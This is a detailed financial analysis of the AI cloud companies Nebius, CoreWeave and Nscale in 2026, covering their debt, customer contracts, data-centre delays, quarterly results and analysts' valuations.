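CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in October 2026 as investors worried about a possible AI bubble, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). Its bonds reportedly yielded about 15%, a sign that investors saw a serious risk that the company would not repay in full. A bond's yield rises when its price falls. At a 15% yield, a bond that pays 9% interest and has five years left would sell for only about $80 for every $100 owed.

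CoreWeave's debt explains much of why its shares fell so sharply. At $49.88 a share, its shares were worth about $28 billion and its debt $46.9 billion, so investors valued the business at around $75 billion. Lenders have to be paid first, so a 10% fall in the value of the business would reduce the value of the shares by about 27%. Nebius's shares and debt together were worth about $76 billion in late August, but the same percentage fall would have reduced the value of its shares by only 12%.

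High yields can also bring about what investors fear. A neocloud that spends nearly three times its revenue on equipment must keep raising money, and at 15% interest, new borrowing would use up all the profit from a good site. Selling shares instead is expensive after their price has fallen. CoreWeave had set up a programme to sell up to 35 million new shares, but selling them all at $49.88 would raise only $1.7 billion, less than 5% of its capex for the year.

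CoreWeave's third-quarter results on 10 November eased the part of the worry that was about demand. Revenue was up 168% on a year earlier. The backlog had grown from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months, compared with just over $55 billion a year earlier. Since CoreWeave also took in $3.66 billion of revenue during the quarter, it must have signed or extended contracts worth about $32 billion. The shares rose more than 7% in evening trading.

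The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, also changed how CoreWeave would borrow. The parent company would sell no more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". Instead, CoreWeave planned a new loan secured on customer contracts, which it expected to be rated investment-grade. In early talks, the interest rate on the loan was 7 to 7.5%. Lenders wanted about twice that for unsecured debt, which depends on CoreWeave's own credit rather than its customers'.

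The plan is sensible, but it weakens the position of CoreWeave's existing bondholders. When the company pledges a contract to a bank, they can reach the income from it only after the bank is repaid. If most new sites go into pledged subsidiaries, the parent's bonds could stay cheap even as the business grows.

CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months, almost as much as Nebius expected in all of 2026. These payments shift risk from lenders to customers, and they show that customers were still willing to pay large sums in advance to a company whose bonds had just collapsed. Customers who wanted the chips may have had little choice, but they could have refused to pay early.

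On 16 November, CoreWeave's shares were at $49.88, still 42% below their price on the day Nebius announced its Meta deal but 25% above their IPO price.

### What Nscale has promised and what it has built

Nscale's first site, a 30-megawatt data centre at Glomfjord in Norway, is inside the Arctic Circle. Its larger projects are at Narvik, also in northern Norway, and in Portugal, Britain, Texas and West Virginia. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft agreed in September 2025 to rent computing capacity in Norway for five years for $6.2 billion. In April 2026 Microsoft added more than 30,000 Nvidia chips to its orders from Nscale.

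Microsoft's other orders are less clear. SiliconANGLE later put them at 300,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in four locations, under a contract "reportedly worth $14 billion". Over five years, that would be about $1.07 per chip per hour, well under half of what Nebius earned on average in 2026, so the $14 billion most likely pays for only some of the chips.

| Project | What the companies announced | What happened |
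|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK | OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, September 2025 | OpenAI paused it seven months later |
| West Virginia | Microsoft's letter of intent for up to 1.35 GW, March 2026 | Microsoft withdrew; Anthropic took the capacity in August |
| Data centre in Britain | Microsoft as the customer | Microsoft cancelled in October 2026 |

OpenAI blamed British energy prices and uncertain regulation for the pause, according to Todorova, an analyst at the investment firm Leverage Shares. Wheatley (2026) reported the Microsoft cancellation in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. Two large customers have now paused or cancelled British projects, although Nscale had built much of its public image on them and had promised to invest $2.5 billion in the country.

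Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent from Microsoft for capacity in West Virginia, and SiliconANGLE wrote that Microsoft had "commissioned" the capacity. But such a letter usually commits neither side to a purchase. According to TechFeed, Microsoft pulled out after reviewing its data-centre plans in the summer, and Google also declined the capacity before Anthropic took it.

Nscale agreed to buy the site from American Intelligence & Power, a company that was then seven weeks old. According to The Information, the seller came out of a merger between the site's developer and 8090 Industries, an investment firm that also owned part of Nscale and had just co-led its $14.6 billion funding round. Because 8090 was on both sides of the deal, outside investors have good reason to ask how Nscale set the price, though the arrangement isn't necessarily improper.

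Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* that Nscale's contracted revenue rose from $51 billion to $103 billion in four weeks. Most of the increase came from a $44.6 billion contract with Anthropic. Nscale has to raise at least $30 billion to deliver that contract, and Anthropic may be able to end it if the funding or construction falls short, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026).

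The margin on this contract looks thin. After $30 billion of construction, $14.6 billion, or a third of the revenue, is left for running costs, interest and profit. At Nebius, running costs alone take about half of revenue. A site with one customer should be cheaper to run, and the buildings and power plant will outlast the contract, but a 20% overrun in construction costs would use up $6 billion of the $14.6 billion.

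Nscale told investors that its signed contracts could bring in $18.1 billion of revenue and $13.6 billion of adjusted profit a year, a margin of 75%. Nebius's comparable margin was 50% in the second quarter of 2026, and CoreWeave's was 61% in the third quarter of 2025. Nscale called its numbers illustrative rather than a forecast, and they assume that it delivers everything it has sold. By the summer, only 9% of its 289,000 active or contracted chips were running.

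All neoclouds have trouble with construction. CoreWeave had to lower its 2025 revenue forecast because an outside developer was late with a data centre, though Fortune (2025) reported that the customer accepted a later schedule and kept the full contract. CoreWeave also cut its planned capex for the year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, which shows how quickly a late building delays chip purchases. Nebius is now in a similar position at Vineland. Both companies had working sites elsewhere and revenue to support them during the delays, while Nscale has very little of either.

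### The cost and comfort of staying private

Nscale filed for a New York listing on 18 September 2026, with Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley leading a group of 23 banks. Its backers hoped for a valuation of about $35 billion. The board included Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, but The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026) called the company's potential "untested".

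Nscale's IPO filing showed revenue of $140.6 million for the first half of 2026, 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and a loss of $1.02 billion, more than seven times its revenue (Holloway, 2026, *Nscale IPO filing reveals $1.02bn loss, 1,252% revenue surge*). The Information's *How Nscale's Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called Nscale a "puny, relatively new entrant in the neocloud race".

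In September, Nscale closed a $3.36 billion funding round led by the hedge fund Third Point, slightly short of the $3.5 billion it had wanted, with $1 billion from Nvidia still to come, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*. In October, CoreWeave's shares collapsed, Firmus dropped its listing and Microsoft cancelled the British project. In early December, Nscale was reported to have moved its listing to the first quarter of 2027, most likely March. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to shaken investor confidence and obstacles at the British and Norwegian sites.

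Nscale is private, so it had no falling share price to show customers and lenders that investors had lost faith, as CoreWeave did. But a valuation from a funding round is only the price a few investors negotiated on one day, sometimes with protections that ordinary shareholders don't get. Nobody can test Nscale's $14.6 billion valuation by trying to sell at that price. If the hoped-for $35 billion valuation had fallen by the same percentage as CoreWeave's did in October, it would have been less than $21 billion.

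The contracted revenue is equally hard for outsiders to check. They can see the total, but how much of it is firm depends on cancellation terms, delivery dates and conditions that companies rarely publish in full. Nebius and CoreWeave keep many of those terms secret too, but they must report actual revenue every quarter, so investors can soon tell whether the contracts are turning into sales.

The listing was expected to raise up to $3 billion, only a tenth of what Nscale needs for its Anthropic contract. Its larger purpose is to increase the equity behind the company's loans. Nscale therefore needs the contract to attract the investors whose money would allow it to keep that contract.

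### Does Nebius's technology set it apart?

Nebius argues that its own software and server designs make it better than companies that simply install Nvidia chips. The best-known independent test is ClusterMAX, a rating of AI clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis staff rent machines from the providers and judge them on criteria including security, storage, networks, reliability, technical support and price.

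In March 2025 SemiAnalysis gave its top grade, platinum, to CoreWeave alone. Nebius got the next grade, gold, along with several others, including Oracle, Microsoft's Azure and Crusoe. CoreWeave and Nebius kept the same grades in the November 2025 edition. Amazon and Google ranked below gold both times, though they are far larger and have run clouds for much longer.

Nebius is therefore among the best providers, which is impressive for a platform it launched only in October 2024. But the ratings don't show that its technology is better than that of its main rival, CoreWeave, which also writes its own software for large clusters. In 2025 CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, whose tools many AI developers use to track training runs. The ratings are also one firm's judgements from a year ago, and a customer that rents 100,000 chips may care about different things from a team that tests a few dozen.

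The hardware claim has better support, at least on cost. SemiAnalysis attributed Nebius's low prices in 2025 partly to its custom servers, which avoid most of the profit margin that makers such as Dell charge. But Nebius still has to buy Nvidia's chips, which are the largest cost. The saving is not obvious in the companies' margins either, since CoreWeave's 61% in 2025 was higher than Nebius's 50% in 2026. This doesn't disprove the saving, because CoreWeave is larger and spreads its staff over more machines, but it does suggest that size matters more.

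Nscale is further behind on software. It rents clusters without preinstalled tools to customers who want to set up everything themselves, and it runs a service that charges by the token. To improve its software, it turned to acquiring Anyscale, whose founders created Ray, a popular open-source system for spreading AI work over many machines. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, argued that owning its sites and using renewable power should give Nscale lower costs than competitors that lease. That could be true in Norway, where electricity is cheap, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing.

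### Spare capacity or general AI clouds?

Sceptics see all three companies mainly as spare capacity that hyperscalers will stop renting once their own data centres are ready. The best evidence for this view is how Microsoft has treated Nscale. Microsoft signed a letter for 1.35 gigawatts in March, dropped the project after reviewing its plans in the summer, and cancelled another in October. Sacra's *Nscale wins Microsoft sovereign AI deal* described Nscale's work for Microsoft as "overflow and in region demand", and suppliers of overflow capacity are the first to lose orders when demand slows.

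The hyperscalers' lower borrowing costs make this worse. If a hyperscaler can borrow at 5% and a neocloud at 7.25%, the neocloud pays $0.9 million more in interest each year on a megawatt that costs $40 million. At CoreWeave's October yields, the difference would be $4 million, a fifth of the rent at $20 million per megawatt. Customers will pay that during a shortage. Once they can choose, a neocloud has to make up the difference by building faster, running its machines better or accepting a lower profit. An analyst quoted by Dina may have had something like this in mind when calling CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

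Those more optimistic about neoclouds can point to customers that aren't hyperscalers. CoreWeave has more than halved its largest customer's share of revenue, and Nebius has signed large cloud deals with AI companies. The ClusterMAX ratings suggest that the best neoclouds can serve such customers better than Amazon or Google for AI work. Customers that build their work around a provider's software will also find it harder to leave.

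But a company needs more than a broader list of customers to become a general cloud. A general cloud earns most of its money from thousands of customers, none of whom can damage it by leaving. Anthropic's contract replaced Nscale's dependence on Microsoft with dependence on Anthropic, and OpenAI's contracts did something similar for CoreWeave. The largest AI developers buy computing on the same scale as hyperscalers, negotiate just as hard and have strong reasons to build their own data centres eventually.

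None of the three met that standard in 2026. CoreWeave and Nebius have the software to meet it and have started to win the customers they need. Nebius is probably more interested in small and medium customers than CoreWeave is. Nscale is still mainly a developer of large sites for a few buyers, and it has to finish those sites first.

The companies could also fail without their data centres closing. Sites with a large power supply are scarce and will stay valuable for longer than the chips inside them. If a heavily indebted neocloud ran out of money, lenders or a stronger rival would most likely take over its sites and keep serving its customers. Microsoft's contract with Nebius provides for a transfer to a solvent owner. Shareholders therefore have more reason than customers to worry about whether neoclouds last.

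## What happened to the business and the shares after March 2026

Late on 3 December 2026, Nebius shares traded at $113.47, almost the same as the $112.95 price on the last trading day before the Meta announcement. In between, they had closed as high as $286.69. The business grew throughout, and third-quarter revenue was about two and a half times first-quarter revenue. But some of the data centres it needed for its next stage of growth were late, and its planned spending kept rising.

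### Three quarters of results

The second- and third-quarter figures below come from EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the nine-month totals in Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* minus those two quarters.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
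| Revenue ($ million) | about 398 | 582.3 | 980.8 | about 1,960 |
| Adjusted EBITDA ($ million) | 129.5 | 236.2 | 465.8 | 831.5 |
| Adjusted EBITDA margin | 33% | 41% | 47% | 42% |

When Nebius signed the Meta contract, it was forecasting 2026 revenue of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion and ARR of $7 billion to $9 billion by the end of the year. The ARR target dated from November 2025, when long-term contracts already covered more than half of it, according to Quartr's *Nebius Group (NBIS) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Nebius repeated both forecasts in August, along with an adjusted EBITDA margin of about 40% and capex of $20 billion to $25 billion, according to 金融界's *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026).

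Analysts had expected third-quarter revenue of about $907.5 million and adjusted EBITDA of $357.4 million, according to 金融界. Nebius beat both forecasts, but its revenue included about $325 million of one-time income from a partner. Without that income, revenue would have been 28% below the forecast, though this overstates the shortfall if analysts had already counted some of the income.

The one-time income also makes the profit margin hard to interpret. If the partner arrangement cost Nebius almost nothing, the rest of the business earned adjusted EBITDA of only $141 million, a margin of 21%, down sharply from the second quarter. The true margin was probably higher, because the arrangement must have had some costs and may have replaced ordinary rent. Some decline would also be natural for a company opening new sites, since each needs staff and electricity before it is full. Four more sites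 started to bring in revenue during the quarter.

Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported that profits improved. According to 金融界, Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million in the third quarter and an adjusted net profit of $90.9 million, where analysts had expected a loss of $271.4 million. It still had a net loss of $37.5 million on its continuing businesses, mainly because of interest and the cost of getting noteholders to convert early. Its reported net profit of $393.3 million for the first nine months included a non-cash gain of $780.6 million from revaluing its stakes in other companies, probably mostly ClickHouse. Without that gain, it would have lost about $387 million.

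### The forecasts of 12 November

Nebius published its third-quarter results before the stock market opened on 12 November, together with new forecasts.

| | Forecast in August | Forecast on 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | $3.0–3.4 billion | Low end of the same range |
| ARR | $7–9 billion by the end of 2026 | Over $7 billion in February 2027 |
| Capex in 2026 | $20–25 billion | About $27 billion |
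| Contracted power at the end of 2026 | 5 GW | 5 GW |
| Revenue in 2027 | Not yet published | $12–13 billion |
| Capex in 2027 | Not yet published | $40–45 billion |

Reports differ slightly on the new forecast for 2026 revenue. 金融界's *AI算力需求强劲难掩数据中心交付延迟风险 大摩维持Nebius(NBIS.US)“持股观望”评级及144美元目标价* (2026), an account of Morgan Stanley's research, gives a range of $3.0 billion to $3.2 billion. Analysts had expected about $3.37 billion, so the forecast was disappointing whichever report is correct.

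To reach even the low end of its revenue range, $3.0 billion, Nebius needed about $1.04 billion in the fourth quarter, 59% more than its third-quarter revenue without the partner's one-time payment. The ARR target is harder to reach. An ARR of $7 billion means $583 million of revenue in a single month, about 2.7 times the third quarter's monthly average of $219 million without that payment. Nebius has until February to reach that level, two months longer than under its old target, and it has dropped the upper part of the old range.

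The 2027 forecast depends on this pace continuing. If monthly revenue were $550 million in January and rose steadily, it would have to reach about $1.5 billion in December, an ARR of roughly $18 billion, for the year's revenue to total $12.5 billion. At recent cloud prices of $20 million to $25 million per megawatt, the $11 billion increase from February's target would require 440 to 550 megawatts of new machines in use. Nebius plans to add more than 1 gigawatt in 2027, so it has some room for delays, though the Microsoft and Meta contracts probably bring in less per megawatt.

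Investors worried most about how much Nebius plans to spend relative to its revenue, a comparison highlighted in *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue* (Phillips, 2026). Nebius expects to spend $3.10 to $3.75 for each dollar of revenue in 2027, down from about $9 in 2026. But the gap between spending and revenue, which it has to fill with outside funding, is expected to grow from about $24 billion to between $27 billion and $33 billion.

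Demand was strong. Since the start of July, customers had signed contracts worth more than $12 billion. 金融界 listed the large software and data companies Databricks, Datadog, Palantir and Snowflake among those that had signed multi-year agreements for the first time. The average hourly price of a GPU rose by more than 20% from the previous quarter, and some customers were already trying to reserve capacity for 2028.

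Most of those new contracts were not yet in the accounts. ServerNews put Nebius's RPO at about $38.7 billion on 30 September, up from $37.5 billion three months earlier. Nebius earned almost $1 billion in revenue in that time, so new orders added only about $2.2 billion. Customers most likely signed much of the remaining $10 billion in October and early November, although some may be orders that don't count as RPO yet.

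### Power without permits in New Jersey

Nebius missed its schedule because several data centres that it leases were late. The most important is Vineland, the DataOne site that serves Microsoft.

Vineland has buildings and a customer, but not enough permitted permanent power. *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026) reports that on 29 July state inspectors found 62 large gas generators that DataOne had installed without the necessary permits. None had been there at the previous inspection in December 2025. On 22 September, the state fined DataOne more than $1 million, its largest penalty ever against a data centre. Regulators let the generators run for another 45 days, until about 6 November, according to *New Jersey says DataOne’s 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026).

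DataOne planned to replace the temporary power permanently with the Bloom Energy fuel cells whose layout needed local approval. According to 金融界, it began retiring some of the temporary power while it was still installing the fuel cells, which delayed part of Microsoft's capacity. Nebius now expects to deliver more than half of the Microsoft contract's capacity by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027.

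According to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), the research firm Aterio thought that about 140 megawatts at DataOne's second building for Nebius could slip into 2027, which is consistent with that schedule. Aterio blamed trouble with generator permits and then the delay in approving the fuel cells. The 140 megawatts is 40% of the maximum 350 megawatts that the whole site is designed to draw.

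The delay is costly but bearable. At full capacity, the Microsoft contract brings in about $3.5 billion a year. If the contract uses 300 to 350 megawatts, Microsoft pays $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, and the late 140 megawatts would earn $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion a year. A delay of three to six months would therefore postpone $350 million to $800 million of revenue, most of it from 2027. The machines will also arrive too late to count toward Nebius's February ARR target.

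Many other companies have the same problem. ServerNews reported that 30% to 50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 might not arrive until 2027 or later because of power shortages and other obstacles. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by the middle of the year, builders had started work on only half of the sites due to open by December. Even Oracle, a much larger and older company, had trouble at its sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico.

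Nebius argues that it will have more control once more of its capacity is in buildings it owns. It has added 300 megawatts to its plans in Missouri, bringing the total there to 1.1 gigawatts, and is developing 100 megawatts across several sites in the Canadian province of Alberta. But it has also signed for another 50 megawatts in a leased data centre in South Carolina. Owning a site means Nebius doesn't depend on a landlord, but it still needs permits, a power supply and acceptance from local residents. In its letter to shareholders, Nebius said it did not expect the results of the November US elections to affect construction.

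### What Microsoft has done, and what it means for Meta

Microsoft was the first to tell investors about the delays. When it reported results in late October, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that late deliveries by neoclouds had kept spending on AI infrastructure below plan. Microsoft cut its capex forecast for the year by $5 billion, presumably because it counts some long leases as capex. Hood did not name the neoclouds, but Aterio's analysis pointed to Nebius and to IREN, a former cryptocurrency miner that is building four data centres for Microsoft in Texas.

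Microsoft was also reconsidering how many neoclouds it needs. *Microsoft recorta neoclouds* (Blanco, 2026) summarised a CNBC report of 6 November, whose sources said Microsoft wanted to prioritise its own data centres and was evaluating which of at least six neoclouds to keep, but had not yet decided. A spokesperson said only that the company's approach was based on "flexibility and choice". *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Microsoft was reviewing projects linked to Nebius, IREN and Nscale, and dropping some that it considered risky.

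Nebius says the contracts for its delayed capacity remain in force. Microsoft may cancel a late tranche once the grace period ends, but it would then have to replace that capacity at a higher price. It pays perhaps $12 million per megawatt a year, while new Nebius customers pay more than twice that. Nebius could rent the cancelled capacity to someone else for more.

Losing a tranche would still hurt Nebius, because few AI companies could replace Microsoft as a customer whose contracts banks will lend against. The review is a greater threat to future business, such as the extra $2 billion of capacity that Microsoft may order and the contract's renewal around 2031.

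There is no sign that the delays have changed the early-2027 start of Meta's dedicated capacity. Those clusters are in several locations, and Nebius has not said whether any are in the delayed buildings. The 2027 revenue forecast would also be hard to reach without Meta's payments. The two contracts could still compete for space, because using a finished building elsewhere to make up for Vineland would leave Nebius with less powered space for Meta's Vera Rubin machines in the same months.

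### The price and the value of the company

Nebius had about 14% more shares outstanding by late August than at the end of March, so the same share price in March and December does not mean the same market value. The table uses the share count closest to each date and excludes the 21 million shares covered by Nvidia's warrant.

| 2026 | Share price | Shares (million) | Market value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
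| 13 March, before the Meta announcement | $112.95 | 253.9 | 28.7 |
| 30 March | $92.26 | 253.9 | 23.4 |
| 18 June, highest close | $286.69 | 271.9 | 78.0 |
| August, on pricing the notes | $223.90 | 289.9 | 64.9 |
| 11 November, before the results | $154.69 | 289.9 | 44.8 |
| 12 November, after the results | $128.64 | 289.9 | 37.3 |
| 16 November | $107.13 | 289.9 | 31.1 |
| 3 December, late | $113.47 | 289.9 | 32.9 |

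The company was worth about $4.2 billion more in December than before the Meta announcement. Almost all of the increase came from issuing new shares. Share sales in the second quarter raised $2.86 billion, and the August exchange turned $800 million of debt into shares. By December, someone who bought on 13 March had gained almost nothing, and someone who bought at the close on the day of the announcement had lost 13%.

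Investors had also become much less willing to pay for growth. In March, the company's market value was about nine times the revenue it forecast for 2026, but by December it was only about 2.6 times the forecast for 2027. Part of the fall is reasonable, since Nebius had far more debt by then and lenders are paid before shareholders. The rest suggests that many investors doubted the forecast or that the revenue would leave much profit.

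The rise to $286.69 is just as hard to justify from the forecasts. Between 30 March and 18 June the shares more than tripled, while the company's revenue forecast for 2026 stayed the same. Investors must have been raising their hopes for later years, partly because computing prices were rising. The shares then lost 46% before Nebius published its third-quarter results, which was nearly three-quarters of their total fall from the June high to 16 November.

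### Company news and sector news

Some of that earlier fall had little to do with Nebius. In October, investors sold neoclouds in general because they feared the companies were borrowing too much. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) described GPU demand as strong but expansion as dependent on debt, and cited a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds would struggle to stay independent. Higher interest rates hurt companies that have to keep borrowing, even if their customers pay on time, and ServerNews linked one fall in the shares of CoreWeave, Oracle and other indebted AI companies to expectations that the US central bank would raise rates.

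The news from Microsoft was partly about Nebius, which, like IREN, was behind schedule on sites for Microsoft and was included in its review. On 5 November, each company's shares fell roughly 20%. By the next day, the shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN had fallen by almost half in a month, according to Blanco.

Nebius's own report caused most of the next large drop. The company had confirmed the delays investors suspected and announced more spending than they expected. The shares lost 17% on 12 November, about 10% on the 13th and 7.6% on the 16th, a total of 30.7% in three trading days.

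But the sector was falling at the same time. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that week, which unsettled investors in AI companies generally. CoreWeave fell 6.1% on 16 November, so only about 1.5 percentage points of Nebius's 7.6% loss that day need a separate explanation. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Nebius shares rose 6% between 16 November and 3 December, but a move of that size is ordinary for them and may have had causes other than his return.

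From 13 March to 16 November, CoreWeave's shares fell about 38%, while Nebius's fell 5%. If Nebius had fallen as much as CoreWeave, its shares would have been at about $70. The comparison overstates Nebius's strength, because CoreWeave's heavier debt makes its shares fall further when the sector is out of favour. Even so, Nebius seems to have kept some of the standing it gained with investors during 2026, which its own share price alone would not show.

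Phillips also noted that Soros Fund Management had sold all 310,000 of its Nebius shares between the end of June and the end of September. The sale was well timed, but it is weak evidence of anything else, because the stake was only about 0.1% of the company and funds sell for many reasons.

### Why analysts disagree

| Firm | Target after the results | Change | Compared with $107.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
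| Citi | $215 | Lowered on 16 November | +101% |
| Morgan Stanley | $144 | Unchanged | +34% |
| D.A. Davidson | $125 | Lowered from $250 | +17% |

D.A. Davidson, whose analyst Alexander Platt had been among the most enthusiastic in March, halved its price target. Citi still thought the shares should double. According to Phillips, Barron's found that analysts saw the spending, not the demand, as the problem.

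Morgan Stanley's analysts, Ryan Lountzis and Adam Wood, lowered their 2026 revenue forecast by 10%, to $3.05 billion, but raised those for 2027 and 2028 by about 10% each, to $12.0 billion and $21.0 billion. Prices, demand and customers' growing willingness to pay in advance encouraged them, but they kept their neutral rating because Nebius still has to finish the data centres and raise a great deal of money. They expect it to spend $74 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2028.

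Their target values the whole business at six times its adjusted EBITDA in 2028, and then subtracts what it will owe:

*Share price = (6 × EBITDA in 2028 − net debt at the end of 2027) ÷ number of shares*

At six times EBITDA of $13.3 billion, the business is worth about $80 billion. The target of $144 a share values the equity at $45 billion, based on 311 million shares, including Nvidia's. The remaining $35 billion or so is net debt. Because the debt is fixed, small changes in the other assumptions change the target a lot. A multiple of five would lower it to about $101, and a multiple of seven would raise it to about $187. If EBITDA were 10% lower, the target would be about $118.

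Lountzis and Wood also described a good outcome, in which the shares reach $400, and a bad one, in which they fall to $70. In the good outcome, Nebius has more than 5 gigawatts in operation by the end of 2030, a broader group of customers, lower costs than its rivals and real income from software. In the bad one, the supply of computing has caught up with demand, the hyperscalers compete harder and data centres are harder to finish than expected.

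Optimists and pessimists agree on most of what happened in 2026. Optimists think the Vineland delay postpones revenue by a few months, and that Nebius may even rent out its later capacity at higher prices. Pessimists see it as a sign of the delays to expect when Nebius tries to build several times as much the following year. The first real test is the second quarter of 2027, when Microsoft should have all its machines and Meta's should be arriving.

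They also differ on what computing will cost to rent after 2027. Nebius can reach its 2027 forecast at today's prices, but the value of the business in 2028 and later depends on contracts it hasn't signed. Customers who now want to reserve 2028 capacity would have less reason to hurry if the hyperscalers finished their own sites.

The cost of raising money may matter soonest, and it depends partly on the share price. If Nebius funded the rest of its 2027 capex entirely by selling new shares, it would have to sell 53 million to 100 million at $113 each, about three-quarters more than at $200. At $113, none of the notes it sold in 2026 would be worth converting into shares. Existing shareholders would avoid the dilution from conversion, but Nebius would have to repay about $11.9 billion in cash from 2030 onwards.
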